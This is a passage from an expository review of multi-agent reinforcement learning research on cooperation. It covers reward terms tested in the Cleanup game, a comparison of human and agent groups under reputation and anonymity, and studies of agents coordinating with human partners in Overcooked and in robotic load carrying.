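A virtual player copies what people did. Researchers can also bring human behaviour into training by guessing why people cooperate and adding that motive to each agent's reward as an extra term. They have tried many such terms in Cleanup, a simulated game in which players earn points by picking apples, which grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. For one of these terms, a concern for reputation, they also had groups of people play the game and compared them with the agents.

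### The orchard and the river

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of Cleanup in which five players move around a grid and see only the squares near them. Players earn one point for each apple they pick. Waste keeps entering the river, and apples grow more slowly as it builds up, stopping entirely past a certain level. Cleaning works only at short range, so a player has to walk to the river and earns nothing while there. Players can also fine each other, in which case the player who fines loses 1 point and the target loses 50. A game lasts 1,000 steps and starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow.

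Cleanup is a public goods game, like the four-player game with the common pot, but contributing takes many small movements, and it matters where and when a player makes them. Agents trained only on their own points don't learn to contribute. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), groups of such agents finished with an average combined score of −9.9. They would have scored higher by standing still, because players lose points only through fines.

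### Guilt and envy

Inequity aversion charges an agent for unequal payoffs. The formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who used it to explain how people behave in laboratory games. With n players and payoffs u, agent i's reward is

rᵢ = uᵢ − α/(n − 1) · Σ max(uⱼ − uᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ max(uᵢ − uⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other players j. The weight α sets the charge for having less than others (loosely, envy), and β the charge for having more (guilt).

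In the four-player game, the person who keeps everything ends with 22, which is 10 more than each agent. The guilt penalty is therefore 10β, which leaves a reward of 22 − 10β. Contributing would give everyone 16 with no penalty. The person's two rewards are equal when the guilt weight β is 0.6, because the penalty then cancels the 6-unit gain from keeping.

That calculation assumes that everyone else contributes. If some of the others keep their units, a player who contributes falls behind them and gets less relief from guilt. Leaving envy out, these are the weights at which contributing starts to pay:

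| Other players who contribute everything | Guilt weight needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | No weight is enough |

Any envy raises the weights in the second and third rows further. A designer can choose β for the agents but not for the person in the fourth seat. If that person keeps everything, each agent has only two contributing partners, and agents trained in this company with β = 0.7 would learn to keep their units too. (Agents with a team reward would go on contributing.)

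In Cleanup, players earn points at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues (2018) compare running totals of each player's points, in which older points gradually fade. The best guilt weight they found was only 0.05, but the guilt term penalizes the agent for an apple at every step until that apple fades from the total.

Groups of five agents with a guilt penalty learned to cooperate, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning. Delaying the penalty removed the benefit. The penalty therefore seems to work mainly by giving agents immediate negative feedback for staying in the orchard, long before the apples run out. Envy had no such effect in Cleanup.

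The ranking of guilt and envy did not carry over even to another simulated game. It reversed in Harvest, a companion game with the same apples and fines, where players have to leave the last apples in an area unpicked. Guilt helped a little and envy helped a lot, because envious agents fined the ones who picked too much. One envious agent in a group of five was enough, though the fines wasted a large share of the gains.

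Hughes and colleagues (2018) found that guilty agents succeeded only when they made up a large part of the group, and described them as "quite exploitable". The table above suggests why. This weakness matters more for mixed groups. The agents also received every player's fading total of rewards as an input, so in a group with people they would need a running count of what each person had earned.

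### A preferred ratio between own and others' rewards

Social value orientation is a psychologist's measure of how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee and colleagues (2020) express it as an angle. If the others earn ū₋ᵢ on average, the observed angle is

θ = arctan(ū₋ᵢ / uᵢ),

and the agent's reward is

rᵢ = uᵢ − w · |θ_target − θ|.

An angle of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° that it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° that the others get everything. The person who ends with 22 while the agents end with 12 each is at about 29°. Each agent is at about 52°, because the other three players average 15.3.

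The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. An equality of 1 again means all players earn the same amount.

| Population | Combined score in Cleanup | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 |
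| Varied around 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Varied around 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Varied around 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

Identical altruists all do best when the others get the apples, so most of them cleaned and a few specialised in eating the apples that the cleaning made possible. The researchers credit variety with solving this problem, since the varied population at 75° earned more than three times as much and shared it more evenly.

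The evidence that variety helps is weaker than it looks in the table. The comparison with the altruists changes both the average target and the spread. A population of identical agents at 75° would have separated these effects, but the study did not include one. At 45°, where the study tested both identical and varied populations, both performed poorly. Among the varied populations in Cleanup, a wider spread did not help significantly more when the average target was high. In the study's other game, a variant of Harvest, the identical altruists earned the most.

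### A reward for changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pay an agent for affecting the actions of others. Let p(aⱼ | aₖ) be the probabilities of agent j's next action given what agent k has just done, and p(aⱼ) the same probabilities averaged over everything k might have done instead. Agent k's influence reward is

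cₖ = Σ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ) ‖ p(aⱼ) ],

where the sum runs over the other agents and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The agent's full reward is a weighted sum of this and its own points.

Suppose a neighbour heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if agent k moves and 0.1 if k stands still, and k does each half the time. The neighbour's average probability of heading for the orchard is then 0.5. When k moves, k's influence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the neighbour ignores k, the influence is 0.

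In one trained group, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was pursuing an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when there were apples outside their view. Groups with influence rewards earned more than the comparison groups, and more than the agents that Hughes and colleagues (2018) penalized for earning more than others. The method is also practical because an agent can estimate its influence by learning to predict what others will do, without knowing what they earn.

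The formula rewards influence even when it is unwelcome. For example, an agent standing in a narrow passage changes what everyone behind it does next. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might gain influence in uncooperative ways, and that the result may depend on the game and on the balance between the two parts of the reward. The concern is greater with people, who were not part of the training and might be easier to obstruct than to help.

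### Self, team and system

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, split the group into teams and extend the mixed reward accordingly. An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights that add up to 1:

rᵢ = ψ · (own reward) + φ · (team mean) + ω · (mean of all agents).

They trained six agents in three teams of two, with eight runs for each of 21 credos.

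| Self (ψ) | Team (φ) | All (ω) | Mean reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

The first row is the full team reward, and putting a fifth of the weight on the agent's own apples raised the group's result by 33%. This could not happen in the four-player game, where the full team reward already leads to the best outcome, but in Cleanup the agents also have to find a good division of labour. Under full sharing, a typical group settled into four cleaners and two pickers. A cleaner already received a share of every apple, so it had little reason to try picking. With a small stake in their own apples, two more agents started picking, and the two remaining cleaners were enough.

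Sharing within teams worked for a similar reason. Two of the three teams divided into one cleaner and one picker, and each cleaner was rewarded for the apples its partner picked. Radke and colleagues suspect that full sharing did poorly because of credit assignment. They also note that purely prosocial agents may not be an option in groups that include people, so it is useful to know that agents can cooperate while keeping some self-interest. They tested this only in groups where all six agents had the same credo.

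(The scores of the different terms can't be ranked against one another, since the studies differ in group size, learning algorithm and method of scoring.)

### One hundred and twenty people at the river

In McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, the extra term compares how much players clean, not how much they earn:

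extra term = −α · max(c̄ − cᵢ, 0) − β · max(cᵢ − c̄, 0),

where cᵢ is agent i's recent cleaning and c̄ the group average. The weight α, drawn for each agent from between 2.4 and 3.0, penalises cleaning less than average. The weight β, between 0.16 and 0.20, penalises cleaning more. Falling behind therefore costs about 15 times as much as being ahead by the same amount.

The researchers chose reputation partly because they could manipulate it. An experimenter can't easily change how guilty people feel about having more apples, but can decide whether others see who is cleaning.

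The 120 participants, whose average age was 21.5, came from the participant pool of University College London's psychology department. They first completed six tutorials, which called the pollution "dirt" to avoid priming environmental concern, and then formed 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 games of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions, and half the groups started with each condition.

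- **Identifiable:** every player had a distinct colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five had been cleaning.
- **Anonymous:** all the other players had the same colour, and each participant saw a bar only for their own cleaning.

Participants received £15 plus half a penny per point, and took home £30.85 on average.

The game was a real dilemma for them. Players who cleaned more than the rest of their group picked fewer apples, but groups that cleaned more picked more in total. The researchers classed anyone who cleaned for fewer than 76 steps in a game as a defector. When all five players cooperated, each picked 372 apples on average. A lone defector among four cooperators picked 466. When all five defected, they picked 110 each.

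But a lone cooperator among four defectors picked 150 apples, more than the 110 each player picked when all five defected. Unlike in the four-player game, a player may therefore gain by cleaning the river when nobody else does. So self-interest can explain some of the cleaning that people did, without any prosocial motive.

For the agents, the researchers trained one population of 120 in each condition, then divided each population into 24 groups that played seven games.

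| | People: anonymous | People: identifiable | Agents: anonymous | Agents: identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group score | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

All four measures moved in the same direction for people and agents, and every change was statistically significant.

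### How close the match is

The sizes of the effects are less alike. Being identifiable raised cleaning by 18% among people and 41% among agents, and the group score by 25% and 78%. Part of the difference may come from the game itself, because the researchers changed the settings to suit human reaction times. Only the directions of the effects can therefore be compared. Apples grow at up to 6.7% per step in the human version and 3% in the agents' version. When waste fills 32% of the river, apples stop growing for the agents but still grow at 93% of the maximum rate for people. The human games also ran for twice as many steps.

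For cleaning, the setup made even the agreement in direction nearly certain. The reputation term is computed from information about other players' cleaning, and in the anonymous condition the agents received none about players more than nine squares away. An agent in the orchard that can't detect the cleaners has a low group average to match. Anonymity partly switches the term off, so the fall in cleaning was unsurprising.

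How the groups organised the cleaning is a better test, because nobody programmed that. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reanalyse the same experiment in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* and conclude that people and agents both solved the problem by taking turns instead of dividing the river into territories.

For the people, this seems too strong. The turn-taking score depends on how many trips to the river by others come between a player's own trips. It is 0 if one player makes every trip and 1 if at least four others always go in between. If five equally active players went in random order, the expected score would be

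1 − (0.2 · 1 + 0.16 · 0.75 + 0.128 · 0.5 + 0.1024 · 0.25) ≈ 0.59.

The human scores of 0.58 and 0.62 are on either side of this. A slightly more even spread of the cleaning, without rotation, could produce the increase. The agents' score of 0.75 does look like rotation, so the agents appear to have found a more orderly solution than the people did. The reputation term predicts the direction of a small human effect but does not reproduce the behaviour behind it.

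Human groups cleaned 15% less and scored 20% less under anonymity. That loss is substantial but well short of failure, although the abstract of the 2025 paper also says that human groups "fail under conditions of anonymity".

### From describing people to playing with them

Even a close match would suggest only that the reputation term may describe something about human motives. The questionnaires give this some support. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. But the display that exposed each player's record also showed everyone how much cleaning was getting done, which would help a group coordinate even if nobody cared about reputation. Showing the five bars without identifying the players would have separated the two effects.

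Hughes and colleagues (2025) do not claim that reputation explains the human behaviour, or that only their model could fit it. But they argue that guilt, social value orientation and influence would fail to predict the effect of anonymity, because none of those terms depends on who did what. This is plausible but untested. Training agents on each of those terms in both conditions would test it without new participants.

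This experiment doesn't test whether agents with the reputation term would cooperate well with people, because people and agents never played together. They might cooperate poorly. An agent that has learned to rotate may leave the river because another player usually replaced it during training, but people who go to the river in a nearly random order may not take its place. This would be a population gap, and it could arise even if people and agents had exactly the same motives.

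The match is more useful for training other agents, because an agent that responds to being watched roughly as people do could serve as a virtual player.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Testing whether agents can cooperate with players they didn't train with is cheaper than running a human trial. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of such tests, called Melting Pot. Researchers first train a population of agents in a game such as Cleanup, with no limit on the amount of training. During the test, the agents can't learn any further, and some of the seats go to a "background population" of players that were not part of their training. The trained agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. The score is the average return of the trained agents only.

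The tests put groups that rely on fixed roles at a disadvantage, because the players for each test are drawn at random. Suppose Radke and colleagues' six agents always kept to their roles, two cleaning and four picking. If six players were drawn from them at random, with repeats allowed, about 35% of the groups would have fewer than two cleaners.

Leibo and colleagues report that agents trained on the group's combined reward often did worse with strangers than agents trained on individual reward. This raises a concern about every scheme that shares rewards, though the scoring may explain some of the result. In the four-player game, a visitor who joins three contributors earns more by keeping everything, and only the visitor's reward is scored.

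*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expands the set to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. It proposes the background players' return as a secondary measure, because it may indicate how the agents would affect people. The free-riding visitor would do badly on that measure because it leaves its three companions worse off.

The background players are trained programs. Leibo and colleagues chose this to save labour, since one trained population can test any number of algorithms, and every algorithm faces the same unfamiliar players. People would be slow and expensive, and they would change as they gained experience. Training agents with people is hardly feasible, because each agent in the reputation study trained for 100 million steps, which would take more than two months of uninterrupted play at the speed of the human games. Testing needs far less play. The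 120 participants at University College London produced 336 group games, and Melting Pot's design would allow people like them to serve as the background players.

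## Sharing a kitchen with a human partner in Overcooked

The four human studies described below paired more than 300 people with trained agents, whereas people and agents played Cleanup separately. In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen, and both receive the same reward for every soup that either delivers. Neither can gain by leaving the work to the other, so the main difficulty is coordinating with a partner.

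In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the simulator as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. It has since become the usual test of whether agents can work with partners they have never met. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it for this purpose.

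### Twenty points per soup

A cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 time steps. One cook then puts the soup on a plate and carries it to the serving area, and both receive 20 points. In the original version, a game lasts 400 steps, or about a minute. Most studies use some or all of the same five layouts.

| Layout | What the cooks have to work out |
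|---|---|
| Cramped Room | How to keep out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who should do which job, since each is closer to different things |
| Coordination Ring | Which way to walk round a narrow loop |
| Forced Coordination | How to pass ingredients over a counter, since neither can make a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Whether to pass onions over a central counter or carry them round it |

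An agent that starts by moving at random almost never delivers a soup, so it learns nothing from the 20-point delivery reward. When Urgun and Gungor rewarded agents only for deliveries, the trained agents scored 0 in both layouts tested. Designers therefore add bonuses for intermediate steps, usually 3 points for putting an ingredient into a pot, 3 for fetching a plate when one is needed and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Carroll and colleagues reduced their bonuses to zero over the course of training, so their agents finished on the team reward alone.

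### Two conventions with the same score

In Coordination Ring, the cooks travel between opposite corners of the loop. They can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, and the two directions work equally well. Suppose a pair delivers ten soups when both walk the same way and two when they keep meeting head-on. Each number below is the reward both cooks receive.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
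|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 200 | 40 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 40 | 200 |

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself. If the copy goes clockwise with probability p, going clockwise earns 40 + 160p on average and going anticlockwise earns 200 − 160p, so clockwise is better whenever p is above 0.5. The network's random initial weights will make the agent slightly more likely to go one way, and training strengthens that bias until it always goes that way. It then scores 200 with its copy, but averages 120 with a person who is equally likely to go in either direction and doesn't give way.

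None of the usual group rewards would fix this, because both cooks already receive the same amount. A mixed reward is therefore identical at every weight, and a penalty for inequality is always zero. Changing the training partners would help, because a different policy would then earn the most under the same reward. If half the partners go clockwise and half anticlockwise, an agent that always goes the same way averages 120, while one that watches its partner's first steps and follows can earn nearly 200.

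Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this split among independently trained agents. Some agents carrying an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring set off clockwise, and others anticlockwise.

Carroll and colleagues explain why self-play's much better record in competitive games such as Go is misleading here. An agent that expects perfect play can only gain when an opponent makes a mistake, but it loses when a partner does. In their small example, the agent chooses a move that would earn 8 points with an ideal partner but earns 1 with an imperfect one.

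### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people on each layout and split them into two halves. They trained a virtual player on each half, then used the first to train agents and the second to stand in for people during testing. They compared agents that learned by self-play, agents that learned in a population where copies of the best regularly replaced the worst, and agents that learned mainly with the first virtual player.

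The first two kinds of agent did very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with a virtual player did considerably better with the stand-in than either of them did.

Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk then played all five layouts, with each person paired with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with a virtual player scored higher than the other two agents on three layouts and about as high as the better of them on the remaining two. Its overall lead over both was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation.

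Carroll and colleagues suspect the lead shrank because people adapt. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents kept colliding with their human partners until the person gave way. Once the person has learned to step aside, the pair's score recovers, although only the person is coordinating and the agent is as inflexible as before.

On two layouts, a planning program that chooses nearly the best actions for a given partner did well when it had an exact model of the stand-in. It got stuck in loops when it planned with the virtual player built from the other half of the recordings. The two models represented the same pool of people playing the same game, but they differed enough that relying on the wrong one made the program fail.

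Training with a virtual player may help for a different reason. Imitations of people behave erratically, so they may expose an agent to more situations than self-play does, whether or not they resemble real people. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. They suggested training one agent on arbitrary layouts, which might force even self-play to produce more general habits.

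### A varied population without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the virtual player with 96 artificial partners. They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, which gave the agents different conventions. To vary skill as well, they kept three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then kept these partners fixed while training a new agent to play with them, a method they call fictitious co-play.

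Each of the 114 participants, recruited in the United States, played 20 one-minute games, four on each layout, with partners in random order. They earned a fixed $4 plus a bonus of 10 cents per soup. The average bonus of $6.74 implies about 67 soups per person, or three to four per game. After every two games, participants rated which of the last two partners they preferred. The table shows the co-play agent's lead over each rival in standard errors. A lead above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

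| Rival agent | Lead in soups delivered | Lead in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| 32 agents training with one another | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Trained with a virtual player | 7.8 | 2.0 |

The agent's leads in soups delivered are decisive. Participants' preference for it over the one trained with a virtual player is much less certain (p = 0.047), and that p-value does not appear to be corrected for multiple comparisons. On the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination layouts, participants sometimes preferred another partner.

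The second and third rivals in the table delivered similar numbers of soups, but people clearly preferred the one trained with a virtual player (p = 0.003). The soup count therefore doesn't fully measure what makes a good partner, which is a mild objective gap.

Human data may still be useful despite this result. Strouse and colleagues built their virtual player from five recorded games per layout, while Carroll and colleagues had about 16. Strouse and colleagues noticed no loss of performance from using fewer games, but they suggest that combining human-like partners with a varied population might work better than either alone.

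Varying the training partners' skill mattered more than having many partners. In longer simulated games with a human stand-in, the co-play agent delivered 10.6 soups. When the researchers kept all 32 partners but used only the fully trained versions, the figure fell to 4.7. When they kept the three skill levels but cut the number of partners to four, it was still 8.4. This result is unexpected because the payoff table suggests that a wide range of conventions matters most.

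Unskilled partners stand in doorways, leave onions in odd places and do nothing for long periods. People did some of this too. Strouse and colleagues found that their participants seldom moved, a behavior that an agent trained only with experts would hardly ever have seen.

### Partners who value something other than soup

Every partner in that population, including the unskilled ones, was learning to deliver soup. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners for people with other aims. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by using partners that have their own rewards.

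In their method, hidden-utility self-play, the agent maximises the team reward while its partner maximises a hidden reward, which adds up points for events in the kitchen:

hidden reward = w₁ · (onions fetched) + w₂ · (plates fetched) + … + w₆ · (team reward).

For the onion-only layouts, the researchers drew each reward weight at random from a short list. For example, fetching a plate could be worth 0 or 10, delivering a soup −10 or 0, and the team reward could count in full or not at all. The lists allow 216 combinations.

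A partner might have a weight of 10 on fetching plates, −10 on delivering soups, 1 on the team reward and 0 on everything else. This partner gets more reward from fetching three unneeded plates (30 points) than from helping to make one more soup (20 points). When a soup is ready, the partner gets 10 points for delivering it and 20 if the agent delivers it. A good agent would therefore leave the plates to this partner and carry the onions and finished soups itself.

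Yu and colleagues trained 36 such partners and kept the 18 whose behavior differed most. They then trained the final agent with these 18 and another 18 that pursued the ordinary team reward. The method changes only the training partners' rewards, so the agent itself still pursues the team reward.

In the Distant Tomato layout, onion soup and tomato soup are worth the same, a mixture is worth nothing, and the tomatoes are farther away than the onions. Every partner trained on the team reward made onion soup. Agents that had trained only with such partners kept adding onions when someone else had started a tomato soup, which ruined it.

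| Scripted partner | Hidden-utility agent | Three rival agents |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps putting tomatoes in the pot (Distant Tomato) | 277.9 | 15.6 to 23.3 |
| Keeps putting plates on counters (Counter Circuit) | 78.5 | 53.0 to 57.2 |

The rivals failed even though their training included a suitable reward. In the final stage of training on Distant Tomato, agents earned 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot contained only tomatoes and still had room, and lost 15 for putting the first tomato into an empty pot. An agent whose partners all cook onions has no reason to start a tomato soup and rarely finds one to finish, so it has little chance to earn the bonus or learn from it.

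The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five layouts, most of whom had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first played freely with four agents and ranked them, then played 24 games trying to score as highly as possible. The scores below are averages for games in which the agent took the first of the two cooks' positions.

| Layout | Hidden-utility agent | Best rival | Ranked first in free play |
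|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 336.0 | 339.3 | Hidden-utility |
| Coordination Ring | 185.5 | 193.3 | A rival |
| Counter Circuit | 158.0 | 136.9 | Hidden-utility |
| Distant Tomato | 331.6 | 351.3 | Hidden-utility |
| Many Orders | 384.3 | 322.0 | Hidden-utility |

With 12 people per layout and a wide spread of scores, the differences in the first, second and fourth rows could easily be due to chance. In Counter Circuit and Many Orders, the lead is about one and three extra soups per game, respectively. In Distant Tomato, people preferred an agent that scored no higher. During free play they could cook whatever they liked, and this agent went along with their choice. In the scored games they had a reason to make the quicker onion soup, which all four agents handled well.

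Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing can be explained by some hidden reward. The proof doesn't cover people who change their play in response to the agent, as the participants in the first study did. The method also needs a designer to list the events that people might care about. A person with a preference outside the list, such as keeping soups off the counters in someone else's half of the kitchen, may be as unfamiliar to the agent as the tomato cook was to the rival agents.

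### New kitchens as well as new partners

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) traced failures with unfamiliar partners largely to poor state coverage. The agents reach situations they rarely met in training, which harms their performance more than any sophisticated coordination problem. This would explain why Strouse and colleagues found untrained partners so useful, and it makes the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely more plausible.

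If unfamiliar situations are the problem, varying the kitchen during training should help even when the partner stays the same. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, in effect ran the experiment proposed in 2019. They trained an agent by self-play on program-generated layouts in which the cooks could always reach onions, plates, a pot and a serving area. According to Zhang and colleagues (2026), the agent cooperated effectively with new human partners although it had trained only with itself. However, when Jha and colleagues varied the partners as well as the kitchens, standard networks did not perform well.

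Which kitchens the agent practises in also matters. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compares choosing them by the score the agent achieves with choosing them by its regret, an estimate of how far it falls short of the best possible score. In tests with a model of human play as the partner, choosing by score gave better results in all five layouts.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners. They trained partners by self-play across generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of six of them. They then trained a new agent with this group, again across generated kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move. Without this prediction task, the agent did clearly worse with unfamiliar agents.

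The agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent is carrying an onion, and one pot holds two onions while another holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot and leave the partner to supply the remaining onions. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to add its onion to the pot that holds two, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

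Seventy-three people played six short games each, on either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with a different kind of agent every time. The new agent had the highest average score, and participants rated it as more adaptable than the others, less frustrating and less often in their way. It did this even though it had never trained on either layout, while four of its five rivals had trained on the one in use. The researchers also tested the agents without people on 100 generated layouts, where those trained on a single kitchen failed.

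The fifth rival, the cross-environment agent, had trained in many kitchens but only by self-play. The new agent differed from it in both its training partners and its prediction task, so the human scores don't show how much each contributed. The new agent's lead over the specialists probably didn't come from training with partners whose conventions were more varied. Its partners scored 0.30 on a measure of how differently training partners act in the same situation, averaged over the five standard layouts, while those of three rivals scored between 0.31 and 0.43. In Coordination Ring, the new agent's partners were the least varied of the four groups.

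Conventions still matter in other games. In a foraging task with two goals, where both agents must stand on the same one, the cross-environment agent scored about half as much as the new agent when both the goals and the partner were unfamiliar.

### Rewards written by language models

None of the human studies tested a different team reward. Two simulation studies from 2026 changed the bonuses instead, using a language model to write and revise them as code.

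Urgun and Gungor gave the language model measurements of the incentives that each draft created. Their diagnostic replays a recorded moment twice, once with a cook acting and once with both cooks standing still, and subtracts the second reward from the first. A positive difference for a useless action, such as collecting an invalid soup (one that nobody ordered), indicates a fault. The search in Forced Coordination went as follows, with one training run per draft.

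| Reward | Gap for collecting an invalid soup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for invalid soups | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Shared credit for useful ingredients added | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Remaining gap corrected | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Supplier also credited when a valid soup is collected | −0.01 | 128.7 |

Removing the bad incentive stopped the agents from making worthless soups, but it did not get them to make good ones. The large improvement came with a draft of the reward that shared credit for ingredients between the cooks.

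In five new training runs, the final reward averaged 87.2, compared with 65.6 for an equal split of the built-in bonuses. Without the measurements, the same language model wrote a reward that averaged 65.1 when it had no tools, only source code and training records, and one that averaged 37.3 when it had the same tools as in the full method. With twice as much training, the final reward reached 168.0 and the reward written without tools reached 163.1. That difference is well within the variation between runs, so the final reward's advantage over the one written without tools was mainly faster learning. The reward written with tools but no measurements reached 101.9, because two of its five runs scored almost nothing. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone, the measurements made little difference to a model with the same tools (380.4 with them, 372.1 without).

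The division of credit mattered in the repaired reward too. For each useful ingredient, it gives 4.5 points to the cook who puts it in the pot and 1.5 to the supplier. When the researchers gave all 6 points to the cook at the pot, the score fell by 67.7 points to 0.4. The 20 points for a delivery don't cause this problem because both cooks share them.

Urgun tested a frozen reward program in kitchens as well as in simulated battles. While writing the program, the language model had access to Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and a version of a layout called Bottleneck. It found that agents trained on the built-in bonuses had left Bottleneck's second pot empty throughout eight recorded games. Agents trained on a revised draft used both pots and made twelve deliveries per game, up from nine.

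On Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which had not been shown to the language model, agents trained with the frozen program scored 58.2% and 52.5% more than agents trained with the built-in bonuses. The reward therefore carried over to new kitchens, but the baseline may be weak, which would inflate the gains. Urgun kept both the program's rewards and the built-in bonuses at full strength throughout training, while the simulator's standard settings fade the built-in bonuses out. The built-in bonuses also go only to the cook who acts, which may account for some of the gain in a layout where one cook must supply the other.

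Both studies tested their agents only in simulation, and each agent cooked with the partner it had trained with. In the payoff table, better bonuses can help a pair reach 200 sooner, but they don't raise the 40 that an agent gets with a partner who goes the other way. Testing the rewards on people would mean training one agent with each reward, using the same varied partners, and having the same participants play with both agents. This need not be expensive, since Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid their 73 participants $11 each, about $800 in total.

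### Reward, partners or evaluation

The human studies compared agents trained for the same task with different partners or kitchens, and these differences were enough to change both scores and preferences. Much of the failure with people therefore comes from the agents' training experience. A bad division of bonuses causes a different failure, in which the agents can't cook even with each other, before any person takes part. It is unknown how much a better reward would help an agent that can already cook with varied partners.

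Testing agents with a simulated partner can also hide real differences between them. In Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues tested their agents with a model of human play before testing them with people. The hidden-utility agent scored 107.4 with the model and its best rival scored 108.8, which would normally count as a tie. With people, the scores were 158.0 and 136.9. They also compared how real and virtual players divided the cooking and deliveries with their partners, and the virtual players covered only a narrow part of the human range. A model like this rarely does anything unexpected, so it is a poor test of an agent built to cope with unexpected partners. Results that rest on such a model alone, like those on choosing practice kitchens, also need to be tested with people.

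Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers, since agents can fail it simply because they lack experience. Their new version gives the two cooks different information and adds chance events. In some of its tasks, the partners have to settle on how to signal to each other during the game. Experience with many kitchens may help less in these tasks, because a signal's meaning depends on the partner.

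## Robots that carry loads with people

In Overcooked, a partner who goes the wrong way makes the pair deliver less soup. When a person and a robot carry a table together, the same mistake pulls on both of them and may make them drop the table. Physical work therefore adds a dynamics gap to the population gap, and a dropped load alone isn't enough to tell which gap caused the failure.

In *Cognition to Control*, Zhang, Zhao and Tseng (2026) trained a humanoid robot to push and carry loads with a simulated partner, then replaced the simulated partner with a person.

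### Two simulated carriers with one reward

In the simulator, two carriers hold one rigid load and learn separate policies at the same time. A vision-language model proposes a route for the load as a series of waypoints. A standard controller turns the route into a basic command, which each policy adjusts twice a second, for example by changing the carrier's walking speed, height or hand positions. Another controller runs 100 times a second to keep the robot balanced.

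Both carriers receive the same team reward. The paper's first version, from March 2026, gives it as

R = w₁ · Δd − w₂ · (|z₁ − z̄| + |z₂ − z̄| + |z₃ − z̄| + |z₄ − z̄|) − w₃ · D,

where the w's are weights.

- **Progress**, Δd, is how far the load has moved towards the next waypoint. It counts only while the load stays close to the route.
- **Tilt** compares the heights z of the load's four corners with their mean, z̄.
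- **The drop penalty**, D, is 1 if a carrier loses its grip or the load falls too low, which also ends the attempt. Otherwise it is 0.

If the load is level and one carrier lowers its end by 10 cm, the mean height falls by 5 cm. Every corner is then 5 cm from the mean, so the tilt sum is 20 cm. If the other carrier lowers its end by the same amount, the sum returns to zero. Either carrier can remove the penalty by adjusting its end, so the designers don't have to name a leader.

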